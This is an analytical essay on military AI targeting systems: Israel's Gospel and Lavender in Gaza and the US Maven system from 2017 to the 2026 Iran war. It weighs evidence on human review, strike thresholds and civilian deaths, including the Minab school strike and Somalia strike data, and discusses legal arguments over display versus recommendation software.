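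## Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. During the bombing of Gaza that followed, Israeli intelligence officers used several programs to find targets. The best known are Gospel and Lavender, and the dispute over them is about whether they present information or provide actionable intelligence. Critics say they pick out people and buildings to bomb, while the Israeli military says they help analysts find and compare information.

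The evidence comes mainly from anonymous interviews with soldiers, plus some military records, a recorded lecture and the military's statements. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that nobody could fully check the claims unless the military opened its systems to outsiders.

### Buildings, people and homes

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, described it in December 2024 as an umbrella program that draws on hundreds of algorithms. One of them searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide buried rockets. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a list of possible targets. Aviv Kohavi,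 a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

Lavender identifies people as possible fighters. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. According to them, the military trained the program on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar characteristics, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people. Three people also described the scoring to the Post, though some may have been among Abraham's sources.

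A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracks people officers have already marked and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters his family's home. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* says only that the program "purports" to determine where a target is. That caution is sensible if the program relies on phones, because one of Abraham's sources said people in Gaza changed phones constantly or gave them to relatives.

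### The officers' accounts

According to Abraham's sources, before the war Israel bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers had gathered evidence on each one. After 7 October the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever his rank. It didn't know who most of the junior members were, so it needed a quick way to identify tens of thousands of people.

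About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, and concluded that it had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without asking why the program had marked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, just long enough to check that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women. An estimate of civilian harm still followed this check.

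If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. The real number was probably higher. B. said that officers lowered the threshold for attack on days when they ran out of targets, which lets in weaker candidates. At times the list included police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

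B. also said that most of the mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking the target's sex could not catch these mistakes.

Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter, and this is the best supported of the claims. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The newspaper reviewed dozens of military records and confirmed the orders with officers who knew their content. The military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said it had followed the law.

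### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) call it "completely false" that the two programs select targets autonomously in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a statement from June 2024 that was last updated in October 2026. According to the IDF, Gospel combines data from many sources and points analysts to "certain physical objects with greater potential of a military affiliation". The IDF says the analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander decides whether to strike, and civilian harm is assessed separately for each attack.

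The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that helps analysts arrange and compare information they already have from several intelligence sources. It says the database "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and that nobody may treat a person as a target solely because he is in it.

The IDF has described its use of AI differently at other times. In December 2023 it said it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time (OPB, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, 2023). In February 2025 it told the Associated Press that its AI tools "make more targets faster", though not at the expense of accuracy (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, 2025). This is consistent with the 2024 statement if analysts confirm every target, since software can speed up their work without replacing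 them. But the IDF stresses the software's output when describing its own effectiveness, and the analysts' role when answering critics.

Much of the IDF's statement also describes rules, which soldiers may not have followed. Three officers told Kingsley that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. The military replied that this was never its policy, and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Abraham's sources, however, say the army approved the practice.

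### Reviews of 20 seconds, three minutes or five hours

In a footnote to their 2026 paper, Kahn and colleagues, who ran the experiment with West Point cadets, write that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They judge that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

The only source they cite for this is the Post's investigation, which supports them in part. It reports that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, at least nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. But it also reports that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to corroborate a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. One person said that at certain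 times the only requirement was that the target was male, which is the same check B. described. The Post's article is good evidence against the idea that every review lasted seconds, but it gives no reason to think B. was wrong about his own work.

Verification practices seem to have differed between units, according to at least eight officers who spoke to Kingsley. Some said they confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. The target's rank also mattered. One of Abraham's sources defended relying on Lavender by arguing that only senior commanders were worth an officer's time to verify.

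Staffing gives a rough idea of how long reviews could have been. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's "target factory" around the clock early in the war. If each had worked on reviews for 12 hours a day, they would have needed more than seven weeks to spend five hours on each of the 37,000 people, but only about six hours to spend three minutes on each. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 were reviewed, so the average review time is unknown. But if officers went through most of the list in the first few weeks, long reviews can't have been normal. It seems most likely that some officers reviewed junior targets in seconds, and that nobody outside the military knows how common this was.

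### Thresholds and rules that people chose

Kahn and colleagues' other point, about thresholds, fits the officers' accounts well. The officers said that people accepted a 10 per cent error rate and lowered the threshold when targets ran short. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a later investigation, reports that target officers were apparently content with an 80 per cent probability. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning.

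Review is just as important when an officer sets a threshold. If the threshold is 80, investigating everyone above it will catch many mistakes. Without a real review, the officer decides only what sort of person to attack and the software determines which individuals fit, much as when someone launches an autonomous weapon.

The timing also shows that Lavender did not cause the loosest rules. The order permitting 20 civilian deaths came on the first day of the war, and by Abraham's account the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks later. But the same order allowed attacks on the lowest-ranking fighters, and Kingsley reports that the air force went through much of its pre-war target bank within days. Officers needed new names to keep using that permission, and software could supply names much faster than analysts.

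Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Kohavi's figures support the claim about speed, but the claim about appearances is harder to test because it depends on how carefully officers made each decision.

### The distinction applied to each function

The classifications below follow from what the reporters and the IDF describe.

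| Function | What the user receives | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a known name in Lavender | Phone numbers, addresses and earlier reports | Presentation, if analysts made the links between them |
| Rating a person in Lavender | A score from 1 to 100 | Actionable intelligence |
| Listing everyone above a threshold | Names of suspected fighters | Actionable intelligence, and a nomination if the list goes forward for approval |
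| Proposing a building in Gospel | A particular structure to investigate | Actionable intelligence, and a nomination if it goes forward for approval |
| Sending a Where's Daddy? alert | Word that a marked person is at home | Actionable intelligence |
| Translating an intercepted call | Text in Hebrew | Presentation |
| Estimating how full a building is | A red, yellow or green light | Recommendation, if green means "send this to a commander" |

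Gospel is easier to classify than Lavender, because even by the IDF's account it singles out particular buildings as likely to be military. The IDF and its critics still disagree about how developed its proposals are. The IDF describes something like the first nomination in the American procedure, which only proposes further research, while critics describe something much closer to a finished target.

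A Where's Daddy? alert supplies the time and place for an attack. It doesn't assess whether the tracked man is a fighter, so any mistake in the original label carries over. One of Abraham's sources said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. In that case a person chose whom to track, but he chose them all at once, and the alerts determined when each could be bombed. The IDF doesn't discuss Where's Daddy? in its statement.

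An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but listening to the original call takes an extra step.

A soldier told the Post that his unit used a program to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, based on the number of phones still connecting to nearby towers. The program marked a building green if the estimate was 25 per cent of its usual occupancy or less, and staff could then refer it to a commander. Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war. If a quarter of the district's phones were still active, the program would estimate 10 people and show green, even if 60 relatives had taken shelter there. The green light is a recommendation to move the strike forward,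 though it does not indicate who is a fighter. Kingsley reports that officers often used a similar model, which ignored people's tendency to gather in large groups during a war.

### Whether Lavender can be "only a database"

Wood and colleagues call Lavender "essentially a database" and in the same passage describe how it gives each person a risk score and ranks people by it. Both descriptions can be literally true, because a database can store scores. The word "database" describes how a system keeps information but doesn't specify where the information came from. An entry could be a human observation, such as an analyst's note that a man carried a rocket on 12 May, or an assessment generated by software, such as a model's calculation that he scores 87.

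The phrase "not a list of confirmed military operatives" in the IDF's statement could also describe a list of probable operatives ranked by probability. In that statement, the IDF neither mentioned scores nor denied that they exist. It came close to denying them in April 2024, when, according to The Washington Times (2024), it said it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

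That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In footage that Abraham obtained, the officer described a system that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Abraham added in brackets that this meant the threshold for an attack, but the officer's words could also refer to a threshold for further study. The officer also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture is still strong evidence that the unit scored people, because it does not depend on anonymous critics.

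Kingsley's investigation partly supports the military's account. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, one code-named Lavender, that list the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. On the present evidence, Lavender probably also held scores, though some users may have known it only as a directory. For anyone who saw the scores or filtered names by them, it was an actionable-intelligence system as well as a database.

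### Records that could settle the dispute

*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, opens by stating that an analysis of Lavender shows it violates international humanitarian law. How convincing this claim is depends on whether officers used Lavender as the reporters describe, which the military's records could show.

What Lavender shows by default would be easy to check. If analysts have to enter a name before anything appears, it works mostly as a reference tool. If it opens with the highest scores at the top, it directs analysts to particular people, regardless of any instructions in the manual about independent research. A log of threshold changes would show whether, as B. said, officers lowered the threshold on days when they were short of targets.

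According to the Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. A commander who doesn't know that a program produced a name has no reason to ask about the program's error rate, so the later stages of approval may have been a weaker safeguard than the IDF suggests.

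The most useful record would be how often reviewers rejected Lavender's names, especially if the IDF separated junior from senior targets and included the time spent on each file. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, careful reviewers with independent evidence should have rejected about a tenth of its names. A rate near zero would suggest that they approved most of the mistaken names, while a rate near 10 per cent would support the military's account, provided that a later check found they had rejected the right people.

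## The American Maven system, from labelling video to speeding up strikes

American officials spoke openly about Project Maven when it began in April 2017, so its purpose is easier to establish than Lavender's. It was first meant to label objects in drone video for the Pentagon's intelligence analysts. Over the next nine years the military and its contractors added functions, and software under the Maven name came to help find targets, organise them and speed up strikes. Officials have said throughout that people make the decisions.

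### Boxes around pickup trucks

In 2017 American aircraft were recording more video than analysts could watch. *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission*, a Government Executive article from that May, describes teams of three who watched the footage and typed what they saw into spreadsheets. About 60 per cent of the video was of no interest because the aircraft was flying to or from the area being watched. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran Maven, said analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks.

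Colonel Drew Cukor, the programme's manager, described the plan at a conference in June, according to C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet. The software would draw boxes around objects on the screen, name them and give a level of confidence, alert the analyst to particular kinds of object and put the results on a map. His example was a white pickup truck, which he said American forces chased more than anything else around Mosul. The software would later learn to recognise activities, so that it would classify three people digging a hole in the middle of nowhere as planting a bomb. The eventual aim was to find everyone digging a hole in an entire city and go straight to them.

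An analyst can check the label "white pickup truck" by looking at the picture, but it is much harder to check why someone is digging. Most people who dig holes in a city are probably laying pipes or planting trees. A program that flagged them all would produce mostly false positives, as even a fairly accurate system does when its targets are rare.

C4ISRNET and Government Executive both describe Maven's goal as turning video into actionable intelligence. Shanahan also named targeting among the uses he expected later. He said people had warned him against taking on too much at once, so the plan was to solve a manageable problem, show early wins and then "open Pandora's box". By Klonowska's test, Maven provided actionable intelligence from its first function, the labelled box, while the drone's video feed only presented information.

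### Google's defence and the staff protest

Google supplied some of the early image-recognition technology. When its role became public in March 2018, the company said the technology flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. More than four thousand employees signed a letter against the contract, according to *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026), an essay on the system's later history. Google left the project that year, and Palantir took over as a technology partner.

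The company's description of the software could have been accurate. Flagging an image for review doesn't recommend a strike, and in Woodcock's scheme it would only provide information. But a flag determines which images an analyst looks at first, and in a large collection it may determine which ones anybody looks at. The claim about non-offensive uses was weaker, because it depended on what the Pentagon did with the flagged images. Shanahan had told reporters ten months earlier that he saw uses for this kind of technology in targeting.

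### A vehicle near al-Baghdadi's compound

The military began using Maven's detection software in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. One of the few strikes publicly linked to the software came during the American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in October 2019. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes the strike, drawing on a book about Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson.

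Most American sensors were pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker called Barakat home after a day at an olive press. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and has never released the results of a second review.

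In this account the software correctly detected a vehicle. A correct detection can still contribute to a terrible mistake, because someone must then judge whether the people inside are a threat. The commander made that judgement, but people had missed the vehicle, so he might never have considered attacking it without the detection. The software had a large influence on the decision without recommending anything, although an observer might have noticed the vehicle a minute later and the commander might have reacted in the same way.

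### From detections to orders

Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, displays data from many sources on one screen. It combines satellite pictures and video with radar and infrared observations, which work through cloud, and can add mobile-device locations and social media posts. Computer-vision models find aircraft, tanks and other equipment, and highlight changes such as a build-up of vehicles at a base. Before the war with Iran, American forces had used the system to help locate rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea.

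After a detection, software of this kind can also suggest which unit should attack and send it the order, as in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's artillery example. Maven is their main case, but they also describe where such systems are heading, not only what Maven does now. Staff can arrange the steps as a workflow, one after another or several at once.

Maven has therefore expanded beyond labelling objects in video, both to present information and to recommend action. Its fused map is partly a presentation tool, its detections are actionable intelligence, and its suggestions about which unit should attack are recommendations. An officer who uses all of these in one sitting may not notice the shift from a description of the battlefield to a proposal for what to do about it.

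The software also connects directly to older systems, so nobody has to retype data. This prevents typing errors, which matter a great deal in coordinates, but it also removes a person who might have questioned coordinates in the middle of a town.

The best-known evidence for Maven's value comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps' first test of the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

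The reduction from 2,000 people to 20 is very large, but the comparison is rough. The 2003 staff were fighting a war, while the later team was demonstrating what it could do in an exercise. Communications and databases also improved in the nineteen years between them, so some of the 2,000 jobs would have gone even without AI. The comparison doesn't measure mistakes either. Some of the 1,980 additional people in 2003 probably did little except move data between systems, but others may have caught wrong labels, and the total doesn't show how many did each.

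The rest of the military adopted the system quickly. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every combatant command (a headquarters that runs American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare) had licences by early 2026. Later that year the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders that it would become a permanent programme.

### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Hudson, in an opinion article for Foreign Policy in Focus, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, or only that somebody used its map.

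Planners can prepare the first day's targets months in advance, so a rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone spent reviewing them. The monthly total of 13,000 targets, about 430 a day, is more informative because planners are less likely to have prepared all of those before the war.

At that pace, if the Army's larger staff of 2,000 people each worked a 12-hour day on 430 targets, they could spend about 56 hours of work on each one. A team of 20 would have about 33 minutes of work per target for everything from examining the pictures to estimating civilian harm. The number of people who worked on the Iranian targets is not public, and it was surely more than 20. But the software's main attraction is that it needs fewer people, and unless commanders keep some of the people it replaces to check targets, there is less time for each one.

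On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote on X that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot". He added that AI tools could cut processes from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. These statements can both be true because the first covers only the final decision, but the second means that software now does much of the work used to make that decision.

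Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Other former officials said the software had largely worked as designed, but the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI informs, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

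The role of language models is less clear. In March 2026 The Washington Post reported that the military was using Maven together with Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. A source described the tools as processing vast amounts of data, and the newspaper reported that they could also evaluate a strike after it began. If planners read Claude's summaries, the model had some influence on which facts they saw, since any summary leaves things out, but this does not show that it chose a target.

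Baker thinks the attention to Claude was a distraction. He writes that within days of the first strikes, journalists and members of Congress were asking whether a chatbot had selected a school as a target, while hardly anyone was discussing Maven, the system the targeting ran on. He is right that Maven deserved more scrutiny, but a language model can be one component of it, so the question about Claude was also reasonable.

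### The school at Minab

The school was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. At about 11:22 on the first morning of the war, American missiles began to hit an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound and the buildings next to it. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school. Staff had decided to close it about twenty minutes earlier, after hearing of attacks elsewhere, and were asking parents by phone to collect their children. Some parents had arrived when the missiles hit.

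The local prosecutor put the final toll at 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and some earlier figures were above 175.

The building had once been part of the compound. Satellite pictures show it inside the military perimeter in 2013, but by October 2016 a wall separated it from the base. It had its own street entrances. A football pitch was visible by August 2017, and by 2018 the yard walls were painted pink and blue. The school also had a website. Anyone who looked at recent pictures or searched for the name would have had a good chance of recognising it as a school.

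The reports about what went wrong come mostly from unnamed officials:

- In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The inquiry suggested that the attackers had used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency.
- Two people told The Washington Post that American intelligence had listed the building as a factory or an arms depot.
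- In July, CNN reported that military intelligence systems had warned users that the information was out of date, and that the users had ignored the warnings.
- In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review described a cascade of preventable failures to Bloomberg. They included gaps in the information about the site, cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI. President Trump had also asked for an overwhelming assault days before the war, which left less time to compile the targets.

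The Pentagon has published no findings from its investigation of the Iran school strike. Senators demanded the report in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). That month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In November, the Pentagon still described its investigation as unfinished and had not formally accepted responsibility. Trump first blamed Iran, then said that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose.

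A UN fact-finding mission reached firmer conclusions in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike, that the school was the intended point of impact, and that the attack was a war crime. In its view, the attackers knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and recklessly went ahead. These findings concern the people responsible and do not establish what any software did.

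### Old records and new recommendations

The reports support two accounts of how the school became a target. In one, an old database entry listed the building as military, and staff copied its coordinates into the plan without checking them, so no algorithm needed to detect, score or rank anything. In the other, Maven recommended the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes this finding to Bloomberg. David Petraeus, a retired general, accepts that AI helped with the targeting but believes that a human made the final decision.

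If the first account is right, the software that displayed the entry would count as a presentation tool, because an analyst had labelled the building as military years earlier. Yet the officer who opened the entry would have received a named building, a military label and a set of coordinates, which is everything an actionable-intelligence system would have supplied. The display test depends on whether software has interpreted the data, not on the age of the data, which may have caused the deaths in this case.

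The American manual tells staff to keep schools on a no-strike list, but this safeguard can fail if the list relies on the same records, because a school recorded as an arms depot won't be on it.

If Maven did recommend the site, the old label probably caused more damage than it would have on its own. Without such software, someone has to look up a database entry to see it. Software that draws on the whole database can show planners the entry alongside hundreds of others, and may add a rank or a suggested weapon that makes it look like the result of fresh analysis. The software could also have caught the mistake by comparing the entry with recent satellite pictures, but there is no public evidence on whether it made that comparison.

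If CNN's report is correct that the systems warned that the entry was out of date, people ignored good advice from at least one piece of software. This doesn't contradict the officials who complained of too much reliance on AI, because staff can trust a recommendation on one screen and dismiss a warning on another. But it suggests that a warning is a poor safeguard when staff are in a hurry. A system that blocked any target whose record nobody had checked in, say, two years would have forced someone to look at the building again.

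### Maven in Somalia

The strike on Minab is a single case, but in November 2026 Airwars and the news site The Intercept published an attempt to study Maven's effect across many strikes. The Intercept's version, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), found no evidence for the claim that the software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

According to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

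| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the rise in the number of strikes. If the rate had stayed at 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the increase in strikes, and the other 19 to a higher toll per strike.

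Maven's designers wanted it to find more targets and find them faster, so more strikes would be expected if it worked as they hoped. Software could be exactly as accurate as the analysts it assists and still lead to more civilian deaths, because forces attack more often. The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weaker. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with numbers that small, the rise to just over one in five could easily be due to chance.

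The increase also has a strong rival explanation. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed an earlier requirement of near certainty before a strike (The Intercept, 2020). Lower-level commanders also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these changes.

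The military's own figures suggest that the increase began before Maven. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reports that US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, and quotes Amnesty International as saying that strikes had tripled since 2016. If Amnesty was comparing 2016 with 2018, there were about 16 strikes in 2016. The number would then have more than doubled in 2017, almost entirely without Maven, and risen by about a third in 2018, Maven's first full year.

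Air strikes in Somalia are also hard to attribute because several countries carry them out. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria can credit the United States with strikes by others. Narrow criteria can miss American strikes, because the United States has sometimes passed off its own covert strikes as somebody else's.

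Manson also reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of video from that country. But Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, which suggests that the military was willing to try immature software there.

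The investigation shows that civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, but it can't show whether Maven affected the number. A better test would compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. That would require records of which strikes used it, but the Pentagon rarely discloses them, and they may not exist. When Airwars asked about an earlier strike, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

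In that case, the military later judged that its air strike had more likely than not killed civilians. Around that time, an American official, identified as Moore in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, said that her command was using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". The military could therefore describe the software's role in its operations generally, but not in that strike.

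### The replies of the Pentagon and Palantir

Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war and had left the military better prepared to win "in a responsible, precise, and technologically-dominant manner". The statement gave no figures for how often the software or its users were wrong.

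*Pentagon Denies Causing Civilian Casualties in Air Strikes Over Somalia* (2019) reports how the military responded to earlier complaints about Somalia. An official said that it took every allegation seriously, whatever its origin. The military's Africa command had investigated eighteen reports since June 2017, and the Pentagon estimated that it had killed 803 militants over the same period. The command also said that al-Shabaab, the group it was fighting, had spread doctored footage and forced local people to make false claims. Some reports may well have been false for that reason. But The Intercept cites experts who warned that the looser rules could also lead the military to count dead civilians as combatants, which would make the official count of civilian deaths too low.

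*Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI* reports that a spokesperson for the command responsible for the military's strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific declined to say whether Maven played a part. The spokesperson said that targeting decisions were deliberate and went through established joint reviews. Cooper made the same point about the war with Iran, saying that software prepares the material and people judge it.

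Defenders can add that people made grave mistakes long before Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and elaborate procedures. Software that compared every target with current maps might have prevented either mistake. American forces also have validation boards, legal advisers and no-strike lists, and an officer can reject Maven's proposals.

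The protection this gives depends on how often officers refuse and what information they have when they decide. A reviewer at Minab who saw only the old label and the coordinates could have approved the strike in good conscience even after an hour's thought, but a recent satellite picture might have led them to stop it within a minute. The Pentagon could strengthen its case considerably by publishing how many of Maven's proposals its staff rejected in Iran, and why.

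## Arguments for and against relying on the distinction

Rejection rates would show how often officers overrule software like Maven, but not whether such software deserves stricter treatment than a video feed. The case for stricter treatment has four steps:

1. Identifying and ranking targets involves judgements that a display leaves to people.
2. People under pressure tend to adopt the software's judgements.
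3. Formal approval can therefore conceal a decision that the system largely made.
4. Systems that identify or rank targets therefore need stricter treatment than displays.

This version combines Klonowska's display test with Dorsey and Bo's worry that people wrongly regard targeting software as a harmless aid. A single concealed decision would make the third step true. But the conclusion covers a whole class of software, so it also requires such decisions to be common or harmful enough to justify rules that don't apply to displays.

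### Judgements built into a display

The people who design a display also make judgements about its images and symbols, as well as its alerts and filters. If they crop an aerial photograph at a warehouse's fence, they leave out a playground next door. An orange symbol for a vehicle of unknown ownership suggests more danger than a grey one.

However, none of these choices settles whether the warehouse is a military target. An officer who sees the cropped photograph still has to work out what the building is, and she can ask for a wider picture. If software labels the building "weapons store", it gives her an answer before she has considered the question. So it is an exaggeration to say that a display leaves all the judgements to people, but it does leave them to judge whether the building is a military target.

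Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, similarly writes that as software takes over more of the sorting and comparing, staff move from assembling information to interpreting it. Pfaff thinks this can improve their reasoning. In his example, a model flags the spacing of some armoured vehicles as unusual. Soldiers wonder whether the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences, and look for radio signals and supply vehicles to help them decide. The flag makes a claim about particular vehicles, but it prompts soldiers to investigate, whereas they are more likely to stop investigating after seeing a label such as "missile launcher".

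Pfaff also points out that staff can check the label "tank" against the sensor data, but can't check in advance whether a proposed plan will work. Even if the plan fails, that doesn't show it was a bad choice, because it may have been the best available. How easily people can check an output may therefore matter as much as whether it makes a claim about a target.

### Woodcock's argument about proportionality

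Woodcock objects most strongly to software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate. She argues that machine learning is unfit for this because the legal judgement depends on context, has no common unit of measurement and requires someone to value human life.

A model assesses a new attack by how closely it resembles the training data. It can find that two things often occur together without establishing which of them matters in a particular case. A commander deciding whether to strike a base beside a power station has to consider the campaign, the purpose of the attack and what the station supplies. Woodcock doubts that more data would solve this problem.

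Civilian lives and military advantage also have no common unit of measurement. Lawyers ask what a reasonable, well-informed commander would have decided, and commanders learn what is reasonable through training, experience and the shared practice of their profession. Two reasonable commanders may still disagree. Woodcock objects on moral grounds that software can't grasp what taking a life means because it is neither alive nor mortal.

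Some lawyers reply that developers could program cautious limits on civilian harm, perhaps adjustable by a commander, so that the software would apply a value people had chosen. But whether civilian harm is legally excessive depends on the military advantage expected from each attack, which a fixed limit does not take into account. Ten expected civilian deaths might be excessive in an attack on one supply lorry but not in an attack on a missile about to hit a city.

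Commanders also rely on past cases, so the objection about context is stronger when it concerns new facts rather than the usefulness of precedents. A commander may realise that the base's garrison left last night and that the attack has lost most of its value. Software that never received this fact, or has no field for it, can't take it into account.

The moral objection that an algorithm doesn't value life is weaker, because commanders also use casualty estimates, which are calculations too. How strong the objection is depends on whether people treat the algorithm's recommendation as a final decision. If a program could only warn against attacks and never approve them, relying on it too much would mostly delay or prevent attacks, which is a less serious mistake for civilians. But staff might start to treat the absence of a warning as approval.

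Woodcock and her critics also disagree about what the law should achieve. She rejects simply testing whether machines comply with the law better than soldiers do, because she thinks the law demands a certain quality of reasoning as well as a good result. Someone who cares only about results could reply that civilians in danger would prefer whichever procedure was less likely to kill them. Measuring civilian deaths in an experiment would not settle this disagreement.

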